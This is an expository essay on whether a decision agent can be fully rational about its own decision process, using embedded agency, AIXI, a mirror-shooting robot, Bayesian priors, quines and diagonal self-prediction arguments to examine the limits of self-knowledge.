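# Can a decision agent be fully rational about its own decision process?

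## What does it mean for an agent not to see its own decision process?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In its standard problems, an agent looks at the world, works out what would probably follow from each option, and picks one. But the agent is also part of the world, and sometimes the right choice depends on facts about the agent. A driver deciding whether to start a long trip late at night has to consider both the weather and how well she judges her own tiredness. Her judgement may be harder to check than the weather, because she has to use that same judgement to check it.

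A *decision agent* is anything that takes in observations, evaluates options and selects one. People and firms qualify, and perhaps much simpler things do too. In *Embodied Heuristics* (2021), the psychologist Gigerenzer finds the earliest form of decision-making in bacteria such as *E. coli*, which swims straight or changes course at random depending on chemical signs of food, though it is debatable whether a bacterium *evaluates* anything. The agent's *decision process* is the mechanism that turns its observations into its choice, including its senses as well as its reasoning. Its *self-model* is its representation of itself and of how it decides. Someone who says "I always buy the cheapest one" is describing their self-model, which may be wrong. A *blind spot* is a part of the agent or of its decision process that the agent cannot observe or that its self-model leaves out.

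### A small choice, with numbers

The usual measure of how good an option is, given what the agent believes, is its *expected utility*: the value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome, and P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes option A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella.

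| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. Suppose that being encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry and free 8. The walker still ranks the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4, so she should leave it. Even this problem therefore requires some self-knowledge, because a walker who knows which outcomes she prefers, but only vaguely how strongly, cannot tell which set of values is hers.

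The table otherwise leaves her out. Its columns are states of the world, which the encyclopedia defines as things outside the decision-maker's control and assumes never rule out any act. No column covers her habit of misreading forecasts or whatever goes on in her head between hearing the forecast and reaching the umbrella stand, so she chooses an act as if she were outside the situation the table describes.

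### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this outside position with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and his task is to find the presses that lead to the best result. Alexei is a *dualistic agent*, an idealised agent that stands outside the world it acts on and never has to reason about itself as an object.

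The best-known mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. It weights a program of length ℓ by 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly, so AIXI never appears among the programs it considers. AIXI also stands outside its environment in that it assumes nothing there can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it turns its history into actions (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

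Alexei never looks at his own brain. This large blind spot doesn't hurt his play, because nothing in the game depends on how his brain works.

Emmy, the other character, has no such protection. She is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world she reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways she differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a detailed model of it. She can reason about herself and improve herself. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so parts of her can break or work against her. Even her act of choosing is hard to describe. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press, but Emmy will take only one action, and that action is already a fact about her world, so it is unclear what she is comparing it with.

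Most of the theory describes agents like Alexei, although every real agent is in Emmy's position. Some work tries to model agents like Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents that predict their own actions along with their incoming observations, so they start out uncertain about themselves and have to learn. Wyeth and Hutter review several other ways of moving AIXI inside its world. The most drastic treats the agent as only some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe, and they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. According to the blog essay *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, no theory that lets an agent use information about its own future decisions is generally accepted.

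### How a decision process can go unseen

Catching a ball illustrates an *unobserved mechanism*, a blind spot that arises because the agent's senses and introspection do not reach the machinery. When a ball comes straight towards them, catchers run at a speed that keeps their angle of gaze rising more and more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will drop in front of them, and they speed up towards it. If the angle rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their heads, and they slow down or back away. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, but he was working the answer out on the spot and got wrong how the angle is used. The others credited "experience" or said that they watched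 for the top of the ball's flight, which a person standing in the ball's path cannot detect.

Prompting did not help much. In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained what the angle of gaze was and asked 24 students to describe how it would change. For a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for catching, the descriptions scored 28% for accuracy, against as much as 98% for other trajectories, yet the students were equally confident throughout. In a third experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their gaze, then picked from seven descriptions of what their gaze had just done. On the catch nearest to eye level, one of the nine chose correctly. The sample was small, but the result is hard to explain by shyness or forgetting. Anyone can tell whether their eyes are moving up or down, but these people lacked a correct account of that signal even while they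 were using it.

People have some insight into how they decide. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found otherwise for one common sort of decision. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Reports about the method of choosing, such as whether the person had used a shortcut, matched the evidence much less closely. People can often say what they weighed and less often how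 they combined it, but they can hardly say at all how they run to catch a ball.

An *undersized self-model* is a different problem. The agent might be able to inspect any part of itself, but it has no room for a model of the whole. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but leaves each turn of the wheel to her later self. Her self-model contains "I will take the ring road" but omits the many small decisions involved. Some omission of this kind looks unavoidable for an embedded agent because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A model of the world in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail, so the self-model would be as big as the agent.

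Compression partly solves this problem. An agent could store its own program, which might be short, and so have a self-model that is complete in one sense, but still lack the time to work out what the program will do in a given case. Size alone also doesn't prove that a thing can't contain an exact copy of itself. A fractal does, though only because it has infinitely many parts. The firmer limits on self-prediction come from logic.

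The remaining kind is the *self-defeating prediction*. A friend tells a diner, "You'll order the fish, as you always do," and the diner orders the lamb. The prediction was sound until he heard it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about the builders. The diner and the builders have a *contrarian response*, which means they do something other than what they are predicted to do. Many other predictions stay true after the agent has learned of them and reacted to them, and a prediction of this kind is called a *fixed point*. For example, a woman who tells herself that she will leave at eight may do so partly because she said it.

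An outsider can forecast a contrarian's choice and keep the forecast secret. An agent forecasting its own choice cannot do this if the forecast feeds into the choice. This separates self-defeating prediction from the other blind spots. A better instrument can expose an unobserved mechanism, as when Reed and colleagues filmed their catchers and could read the angle of gaze off the film. More memory and time enlarge an undersized self-model. Neither remedy helps the diner, because the trouble starts once the diner has the forecast, however good it is.

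### What "fully rational" could mean

To call an agent fully rational about its own decision process could be to claim any of at least three things.

*Self-knowledge*: the agent has true beliefs about how it decides.

*Best choice*: the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs.

*Self-endorsement*: having examined its procedure for deciding, the agent approves of it and would keep it.

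Best choice is the standard that decision theory ordinarily studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable. An agent with false beliefs about the rain, or about itself, can still meet this standard. Gigerenzer objects that Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, confined it to "small worlds" in which the agent knows every possible state and consequence, and thought that even planning a picnic fell outside them. Gigerenzer would rather judge a rule by how well it reaches its goal in the environment where the agent uses it. His objection is fair for real agents, who can rarely list every possible state. But working out how much worse a blind spot makes an agent's choice requires some account of what the agent should have chosen, and expected utility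 at least supplies a definite one.

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits its own use when applied to the choice between decision theories. He shows that many rivals to expected utility theory fail this test and takes this as evidence against them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, likewise expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They give some credit to a theory that reveals its own flaws by recommending that its followers abandon it, but they do not think it a strong candidate for the right account of rational choice. The test can be weak, because an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold of expected utility will approve of staying as it is but may equally approve of becoming a different kind of agent.

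An agent can have any of these without the others. For example, suppose a catcher runs forwards because he can tell that the ball will fall short. He lacks self-knowledge, because he is mistaken about where that belief came from, but running forwards is still his best choice given the belief.

An agent can also see its own decision process and still choose an option it values less. In Morris and colleagues' studies of choices between homes, about half the participants decided on a single attribute, and most of them could say which. A renter who knows that she decides on price alone, although she also cares about noise, will sometimes pass over the home that she would value more.

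Self-endorsement without self-knowledge may be the most common combination in people. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people tend to look inward for evidence of their own bias but rely on general theories about human nature when they judge other people's. They also admit to bias more readily in the abstract than in any particular case. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, a study of children that found the same pattern from the age of seven, suggests that this happens because bias mostly works below awareness, so people who look for it find no trace and conclude that it is absent. When these people examine their decision procedure and approve it, they are approving their self-model.

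An agent may also know itself, choose well by its own standards, and still not endorse what it does. Causal decision theory judges each option by what that option would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares say it advises its followers to change how they decide as soon as possible. An agent that follows the theory could know exactly how it decides and apply the theory correctly, yet still want to stop using it.

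An agent can understand decision theory perfectly and still be uncertain what she ought to do, because she may be unsure of her own degrees of belief, her utilities, or even which acts are open to her. Philosophers call a mental state luminous if anyone in it can always know that they are in it, and *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* examines agents whose states are not luminous. For example, a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella may not know which decision table describes her own beliefs and utilities. She might still do the right thing if her decision process uses the correct numbers, even though she can't report them. Whether her lack of self-knowledge causes further problems depends on whether her choice, or her assessment of her own decision procedure, depends on what she doesn't know about herself.

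## How can a tiny blind spot defeat a rational procedure?

Suppose a guard robot has a camera that can see everything around it except the robot's own housing. The housing carries a gun with a laser sight, which projects a narrow beam to show where the gun is pointing. The robot can aim and fire the gun but has never seen it or any other part of itself. Its only rule is to fire at anything that aims a laser at it. This rule works well because the intruders it meets also use laser sights.

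One night the robot comes to a wall of polished steel that acts as a mirror. In it, the robot sees a machine carrying a gun, with a laser pointing roughly at the robot. It reasons that the machine is probably about to shoot, and that it will be safer if it shoots first. When it turns to take aim, the machine in the steel turns too, and the laser now points straight into the robot's camera, which seems to confirm the threat. The robot fires, and the shot bounces off the steel and hits the robot.

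Each step follows from the one before, but the robot goes wrong because its hypotheses don't include "that is me." A glass mirror might have hidden the mistake altogether, since the glass would have shattered, the machine the robot saw would have vanished, and the robot would have counted another success for its rule.

To check whether the fault lies in the rule, which leaves no room for judgement, we can have the robot compare expected utilities instead. Suppose it assigns −100 to getting shot, whoever fires, and 0 to any other outcome.

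| | The machine is an enemy | The machine is the robot's reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | −100 |
| Hold fire | −100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the robot is looking at its own reflection, then

EU(fire) = −100 × p

EU(hold fire) = −100 × (1 − p)

and it should fire whenever p is below one half. A robot that lacks the hypothesis has p = 0, so firing is worth 0 to it and holding fire −100. It shoots itself while meeting the best-choice standard perfectly. If it drew up the table itself, it would leave out the right-hand column.

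### A prior of zero and a prior of one in a thousand

An agent's *prior* is the probability it gives to a hypothesis before it sees the evidence. The standard way to revise a prior is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once the agent has seen E. If P(H) is zero, P(H | E) is zero whatever the evidence. The robot could see the room behind it reflected in the steel, with the lettering on the doors reversed, and p would still be 0.

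Now suppose the robot's prior for "that is me" is 0.001. The robot moves left or right at random and watches the other machine. A reflection always matches the robot's move, whereas an enemy moving independently matches half the time. Each match is therefore twice as likely if the robot is looking at itself, so it doubles the odds of "that is me", which start at 1 to 999.

| Matching moves | Odds of "that is me" | Probability | EU(fire) | EU(hold fire) |
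|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 | −0.1 | −99.9 |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 0.031 | −3.1 | −96.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 0.506 | −50.6 | −49.4 |
| 20 | about 1,050 to 1 | 0.999 | −99.9 | −0.1 |

After ten matches the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and the robot's best choice switches from firing to holding fire. After twenty, the robot is nearly certain of the hypothesis it first thought unlikely. A much smaller prior would only have delayed the switch. From a prior of p, the robot needs about log₂(1/p) matches to reach even odds, which is 20 for a prior of one in a million and 30 for one in a billion. If the prior is zero, no number of matches is enough.

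The camera is equally poor in both versions, and even after twenty moves the second robot has not looked directly at its own housing, but it has worked out what it cannot see. Some animals do something similar. In the mirror test, developed by the psychologist Gordon Gallup in 1970, an experimenter puts a spot of dye on a part of an animal's body that it cannot see directly, then watches whether it uses a mirror to find the spot. According to the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition*, several species have shown at least a rudimentary form of self-recognition. *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* describes a related advantage that people have over mice. A mouse cannot correct for an optical illusion because it doesn't know that it has a visual cortex, but a person can realise that part of a strange image comes from their own way of seeing. An agent can therefore make up for a gap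 in its senses by inference, if the right hypothesis is available to it.

The arithmetic depends on two simplifications, one of which is that an enemy moves independently. Suppose the robot gives zero probability to "that is me" but 0.001 to "that is an enemy who copies my every move". After twenty matches, it will be about 1,050 to 1 confident that it faces a copycat, when it should have concluded that it was seeing its own reflection. Even a robot that considers both hypotheses can't tell them apart by moving left and right, because it expects a match every time under either one. It needs another test, perhaps one fast enough to expose a copier's reaction time.

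The other simplification is that a reflection *always* matches. A robot that assumes this gives a mismatch zero probability under the hypothesis "that is me", so one misread camera frame would permanently rule out that hypothesis even when it is true. Allowing for a 1% error rate avoids this. A match then multiplies the odds by 1.98 and a mismatch by 0.02, so about six matches make up for one mismatch.

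The robot also has to find the test worth running. At a prior of 0.001, finding out whether the machine is a reflection prevents a loss of 100 units one time in a thousand, an average benefit of 0.1. But if the machine is an enemy, the robot's test movements give it time to shoot. A one in a thousand risk of being shot during the test is enough to cancel the benefit. A robot that faces a larger risk should, by its own estimates, fire at once, so it will never make the twenty moves that would have corrected its belief.

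*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a much more general version of this problem affects AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. AIXI's prior gives every computable environment nonzero weight. But for any computable policy, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards do not fall too close to zero. The prior can do this by putting most of its weight on worlds in which departing from the policy ends all reward. AIXI then never departs from the policy, so it never discovers that departing would have been harmless. Possible remedies include adding a component that makes the agent explore, or making the agent optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. The robot would then make some of the left and right moves even when it calculates that another action is better.

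### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses an agent considers. For an agent that uses Bayes' rule, this means the truth has a prior probability above zero. Much of the case for trusting such an agent depends on this assumption.

One way to score a forecaster is by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an agent gives the truth a prior of w, its total score will never fall more than log₂(1/w) behind that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the beginning, however long they predict. The limit is about 10 for a prior of 0.001, the same as the number of moves the robot needed to reach even odds, and there is no limit for a prior of zero. The limit for nonzero priors is roughly why AIXI, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, can do reasonably well in all computable environments despite its uncertainty.

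Without realizability, an agent can become very sure of something false. Suppose a gambler tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or that it lands heads one-third of the time. He starts at even odds and applies Bayes' rule correctly, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, he gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin is biased towards heads. A later run of tails may make him just as sure that it is biased towards tails.

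AIXI has a gap that resembles the mirror robot's. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue, imagines that AIXI has a physical body and considers dropping an anvil on it. AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will keep calculating correctly, so it has no hypothesis in which damage to an object corrupts AIXI's memory. Pointing a sensor at the hardware that stores the memory would not help, because AIXI could learn to predict the sensor's readings very well without ever treating the hardware as part of itself. Training by reward doesn't obviously help either, since punishment after the anvil falls would come too late.

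A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports that Hutter thinks the anvil will not matter in practice, because an agent will form a self-model by watching itself act through its own camera. That would fill a gap in what the agent senses, but it would make up for a missing hypothesis only if AIXI has an adequate substitute, which it may. In some of the programs AIXI considers, the world responds to its actions up to a certain moment and ignores them afterwards. Such a program never describes AIXI's body as AIXI, but it correctly predicts the anvil's main consequence. If AIXI survives a few smaller accidents, it might come to favour programs of this kind. AIXI may therefore be closer to the robot with a prior of 0.001 than to the robot with a prior of zero, though whether it would reach the right conclusion before the first anvil depends on how much weight those programs start with.

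Realizability is especially hard to achieve when the world contains other agents that reason in the same way. An agent can learn to predict the others if its prior gives their policies some probability, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. But the others choose best responses to agents like it, so the set of policies it considers must also contain the best responses of agents that consider that same set. AIXI doesn't meet this condition because it is never among the programs it considers, so two AIXIs facing each other would each be missing from the other's hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a set that does meet it, containing every computable policy and the best responses for a wide range of priors over the set. Agents can therefore in principle include one another in their hypotheses, which earlier work had achieved only for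 small sets.

Another approach is to do without realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy discusses in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), lets an agent hold hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 each day may know the pattern on even days but have no idea about odd days. An ordinary Bayesian would have to assign a probability to every possible sequence of digits for the odd days. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set of probability distributions that fit what it knows, and chooses the action whose worst case within that set is best. Kosoy says that one difficulty with averaging over the set instead is that it is unclear what such an average would be when the space of possibilities has infinitely many dimensions. Averaging would also replace the agent's ignorance about the odd days with a definite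 claim that might be false.

Infra-Bayesianism would help the mirror robot only in some cases. If the robot's partial hypothesis were "something is out there and I can't tell how it will respond to a shot", the worst case of firing would include the shot coming back, so the robot would have a reason to be careful. But if every possibility in its set were some kind of enemy, planning for the worst would make it fire sooner.

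A simpler safeguard is to notice when every available hypothesis is doing badly. If the robot believes that its enemy moves independently, it should expect twenty matches in a row about once in a million attempts. It could treat such a run as a sign that it has left something out and look for new hypotheses, as people often do, although Bayes' rule doesn't tell it how to find them. Inventing a new hypothesis can therefore repair the omission, though revising probabilities alone never will. This safeguard fails if the robot already believes in copycats, because twenty matches are just what it would expect from a copycat and so wouldn't surprise it.

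### Why a small gap can do great harm

A robot that never considers the hypothesis "that is me" when it sees its reflection may still be right about everything else in the building. Whether this blind spot matters depends on how often the robot encounters a mirror and who controls how often that happens.

Suppose that a flaw affects 1% of the situations an agent could face. The agent gets full value from each of the others and nothing from these. If situations arrive at random, the flaw costs 1% of the total. If an opponent chooses the situation and knows about the flaw, the agent gets nothing at all. When an opponent chooses a share s of the situations and the rest arrive at random, the loss is

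s + 0.01 × (1 − s)

which for s = 0.1 comes to about 11%. Most of that loss comes from the opponent's reach, and halving the size of the flaw would hardly change it. The mirror robot's opponents don't even need to understand its reasoning. An intruder who has once seen it shoot at its reflection can carry a sheet of polished steel.

*Diagonalization, a Slightly More Rigorous Model of Paranoia* describes how a more capable opponent could find such a flaw for itself. The opponent simulates a smaller agent, sees how it would respond, and acts to exploit that response. The essay's defences obstruct each step of this process. They could protect the robot by making it harder for an intruder to learn what a mirror does to it, though the flaw would remain. The essay describes its strategies as mostly making the enemy less good at causing harm, and it leaves out other agents who might help, such as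 auditors. An auditor would help the robot a great deal, since anyone standing next to it could tell it what it was looking at.

The 1% figure for random situations also assumes that the agent survives its failures. If each failure is fatal, an agent with a flaw covering 1% of situations has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred random situations and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred.

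An agent's search for the best option can also lead it into its own blind spot. Suppose the mirror robot picks its patrol from a hundred possible routes, aiming to stop as many intruders as it can. It judges 99 of them correctly, and they are worth between 0 and 10. The last route runs through a hall of glass mirrors. The robot values this route at 50 because it expects to meet and shoot many armed machines there, but it will only break the mirrors and leave the real intruders alone. It takes this route every night. If it chose at random, it would go there about one night in a hundred. Its mistake makes a bad option look like the best one, so a more thorough search would only make it more certain to find the mirrors.

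*Does Robust Agency Require a Self?* argues from similar considerations that an agent can act reliably in disruptive or hostile environments only if it actively maintains a "self" distinct from its surroundings. It presents this as a practical requirement rather than a metaphysical one. The mirror robot supports part of this claim. It has a boundary of sorts, since it distinguishes the gun it controls from the machines it sees, and it defends itself energetically. But it cannot recognise a machine it sees as itself. This weakness could do no harm for years in a building without mirrors, or in one where intruders didn't know about it.

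### The blue-minimizing robot

The writer Scott Alexander described another robot with a camera and a laser in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). It moves forward a set distance and sweeps its camera around. If the blue in part of the image passes a threshold, it fires its laser at the corresponding place and continues. An observer would naturally say its goal is to destroy blue objects.

Alexander puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Each time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, with no effect. Next he covers the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this or to correct for it afterwards. It keeps shooting at whatever registers as blue, which is now anything yellow.

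He then adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module has no access to the robot's code and can learn about the robot only by watching it. At first it concludes, as the observer did, that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. After someone fits the lens, it understands that it is shooting at yellow objects. It may be ashamed, and it wonders why it lacks the will to destroy blue ones.

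The module could learn more than this. "I destroy blue objects" and "I fire when my camera registers blue" predict the same behaviour on most days, but different behaviour in front of the projector. A robot that wanted less blue in the world, and knew how projectors work, would shoot the projector. This robot shoots the hologram every time. A module that initially gave the second hypothesis any probability would soon give it a high one, and the inverting lens would remove any remaining doubt. Alexander sends his robot to a series of advisers. One tells it that it really wants status, another that it contains two agents with different favourite colours, and a third that it needs to learn to pursue its goal more strategically. Alexander thinks each of them has part of the answer, but they all assume that the robot has a goal. In his view it has none, and the goal belonged to the people who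 built it. If the module considers only hypotheses about which goal it has, it also leaves out the true hypothesis.

Even a module that found the truth would change nothing, because it doesn't control the laser. But the mirror robot's reasoning does control its gun, so a single new hypothesis could save it.

Alexander concludes that his robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer." A commenter makes the objection more precise by saying that facts about how the future depends on the robot's decisions play no part in those decisions. If that is right, the robot never had a rational procedure for a blind spot to defeat. The same objection applies to the mirror robot as first described, because it follows a fixed rule. Even if it learned that the machine in the steel was itself, a laser would still be pointing at it, and a robot that could only follow the rule would still fire.

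It doesn't apply to the mirror robot that compares expected utilities. That robot fires because it expects to be safer if it does, and it holds fire when it expects otherwise, as it does after ten matching moves. A commenter on Alexander's essay imagines a similar repair to the essay's own robot. The repaired version pictures the world as a grid of coloured cells, assigns negative value to blue ones, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. It chooses by expected consequences, but it now has the mirror robot's problem. It gives zero probability to a blue cell staying blue when shot, so it will keep firing at the hologram for ever.

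*The Blue-Minimising Robot and Model Splintering* considers a robot that has learned to shoot blue objects because its trainers rewarded it for doing so, and proposes letting the robot improve its own reward function as it learns more. That might help when a robot's goal fits the world badly. But the mirror robot's goal of not getting shot is sensible, and changing it would not give the robot the belief it lacks.

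The remaining form of the objection comes from another commenter on Alexander's essay, who proposes judging agents from outside, by asking whether an action's actual effects explain why the agent took it, whatever the agent believed. By that test, the mirror robot acts on the real consequences of its choices everywhere in the building except in front of the steel wall, where firing causes what it most wants to avoid. It seems too strict to say that the robot stops being a rational agent for those few seconds, since the same test would disqualify anyone who acted sensibly on a false belief. Someone who drinks from a glass with no reason to suspect it is poisoned has made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. But that person would change their mind if warned, while the robot with a prior of zero could understand the warning and still fire.

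## Can an agent contain a complete and correct model of itself?

The mirror robot fired because it had no hypothesis about itself. At the other extreme, an agent's builders might try to give it complete self-knowledge. The size argument shows that the agent has no room for a model of its every part, but it may have room for the complete text of its decision program.

### How a program can contain its own text

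A program's *source code* is the text of its instructions, and a *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without looking it up anywhere. Quines seem impossible at first. A program that prints a text has to contain the text as well as an instruction to print it, so it should always be longer than what it prints. The solution is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as the material that the instruction works on. Here is a version in English:

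Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with an exact copy of the whole line.

The trick has uses beyond printing. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved, in his second recursion theorem, that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text. If the procedure looks for errors in programs, for example, there is a program that looks for errors in itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that the same technique lets two programs access each other's source code.

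The theorem also shows that a self-model need not lead to an infinite regress, in which it would need a model of itself, then a model of that model, and so on. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) uses related ideas to argue that the simplest self-model consists of two systems that model each other. The English quine has a similar structure, in which the first half describes what to do with the second, and the second half is a copy of the first.

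The instruction and the quoted words have to match, however. If a fault changes "twice" to "three times" in the instruction but not in the quoted words, the line will still produce text containing "twice". The damaged program has a complete model of what it was before the fault. An agent that learns by rewriting its own instructions would have to update the quoted copy after each change.

### The text and the present state

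A chess program's code stays the same throughout a game, but the contents of its memory change with every move. Knowing the code is therefore different from knowing the program's current state, and the size argument is much harder to answer for a model of the state than for a model of the code.

Breuer (1995) showed in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system (*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, 2008).

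Suppose a robot consists of ten on-off switches and uses four of them to record the state of all ten. The robot has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states but only 2⁴ = 16 possible records, so an average of 64 states share each record, and the robot cannot tell those states apart. Even with nine switches for the record, an average of two states would share each record. If all ten switches served as the record, each state would be its own record, but no switches would be left to read it.

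Breuer's result assumes that the observer is only part of the system, which is true of any agent that examines itself with some of its parts. The result doesn't identify which states the observer will confuse, and this matters in practice. A driver who wants to know whether she is too tired to drive doesn't need to know the state of every cell in her brain, as long as the states she confuses would make her drive the same way.

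Adding a monitor would not give the robot a complete record of itself. Ten more switches could record the first ten perfectly, but the robot would then have twenty switches, and the monitor would have no record of its own ten. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove a general result. In their model of physical interactions, a system's higher-level component never gains a complete representation of the whole system, however much its power to observe, represent or control increases. They conclude that self-representation can at best be heuristic, meaning a useful approximation. This result applies to the whole physical system, and an agent could still hold an exact copy of something smaller, such as its source code.

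### Working out the result before acting

An agent that has its own source code might try to find out what it will do by running the code. Suppose its decision takes T steps, and simulating each step takes at least one step. A full simulation then takes at least T steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite T. The agent would start to simulate itself, the simulated agent would start to simulate another, and none of them would ever decide.

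Two agents that try to simulate each other get stuck in the same loop. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who accepted that a machine with its opponent's full design could predict the opponent perfectly, but denied that it could do so while also playing the game. He considered perfect rationality unattainable in this sense.

An agent may be able to predict its decision without simulating every step that leads to it. If the last line of a program is "whatever the calculation above gave, turn left", the program can read that line and know what it will do without running the rest. Similarly, a person who always orders the lamb can predict her order without imagining the whole meal. Many agents can therefore predict themselves by reasoning. Showing that some agents can't, even with unlimited time, requires a different argument.

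### A prediction that cannot come true

The *diagonal argument* starts with an agent that must go left or right and a screen that shows a prediction of which way the agent will go. The agent reads the screen and does the opposite.

1. Before the agent moves, the screen shows either "left" or "right".
2. If it shows "left", the agent goes right, and the prediction is false.
3. If it shows "right", the agent goes left, and the prediction is false.
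4. The screen can show nothing else, so every prediction it can show is false.

The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works. A predictor with a perfect copy of the agent and unlimited time could determine that the agent goes right when the screen shows "left" and goes left when it shows "right". This model of the agent is complete and correct, but either prediction would be false once it appeared on the screen.

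An argument about *self*-prediction needs an agent that contains its own predictor. A predictor here is a program that reads another program's text, always finishes, and returns a prediction of what that program will do. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any such predictor there is an agent that runs it on the agent's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong about that agent, so no program that always finishes can predict every agent correctly. A predictor could still be right about nearly all the agents anyone will ever meet, because the agent that defeats it is built specifically around it.

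The contrarian is one of four possible agents in this situation, assuming an agent always responds to the same prediction in the same way.

| Response | Shown "left" | Shown "right" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | goes left | goes left | "left" |
| Always right | goes right | goes right | "right" |
| Follower | goes left | goes right | both |
| Contrarian | goes right | goes left | none |

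A prediction that comes true here is a fixed point. The contrarian has none, the follower has two, and the two steady agents have one each. Because the follower has two, whoever controls the screen can decide where the follower goes. The steady agents can read the prediction repeatedly without making it false.

The two steady agents also raise a separate question, which is whether an agent that already knows what it will do can still be deciding.

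### How common are contrarian responses?

The same counting works for any number of options. Suppose a diner has n dishes to choose from and a friend predicts which one he will order. A response is a rule that gives the diner's order for each possible prediction. There are n possible orders for each of n predictions, so there are nⁿ possible responses. In a response without a fixed point, every prediction leads to one of the n − 1 other dishes, so (n − 1)ⁿ of the responses have none. Their share of the total is

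(n − 1)ⁿ / nⁿ = ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ

| Number of options | Share of responses with no fixed point |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 3 | 8/27 ≈ 0.296 |
| 10 | about 0.349 |
| 100 | about 0.366 |

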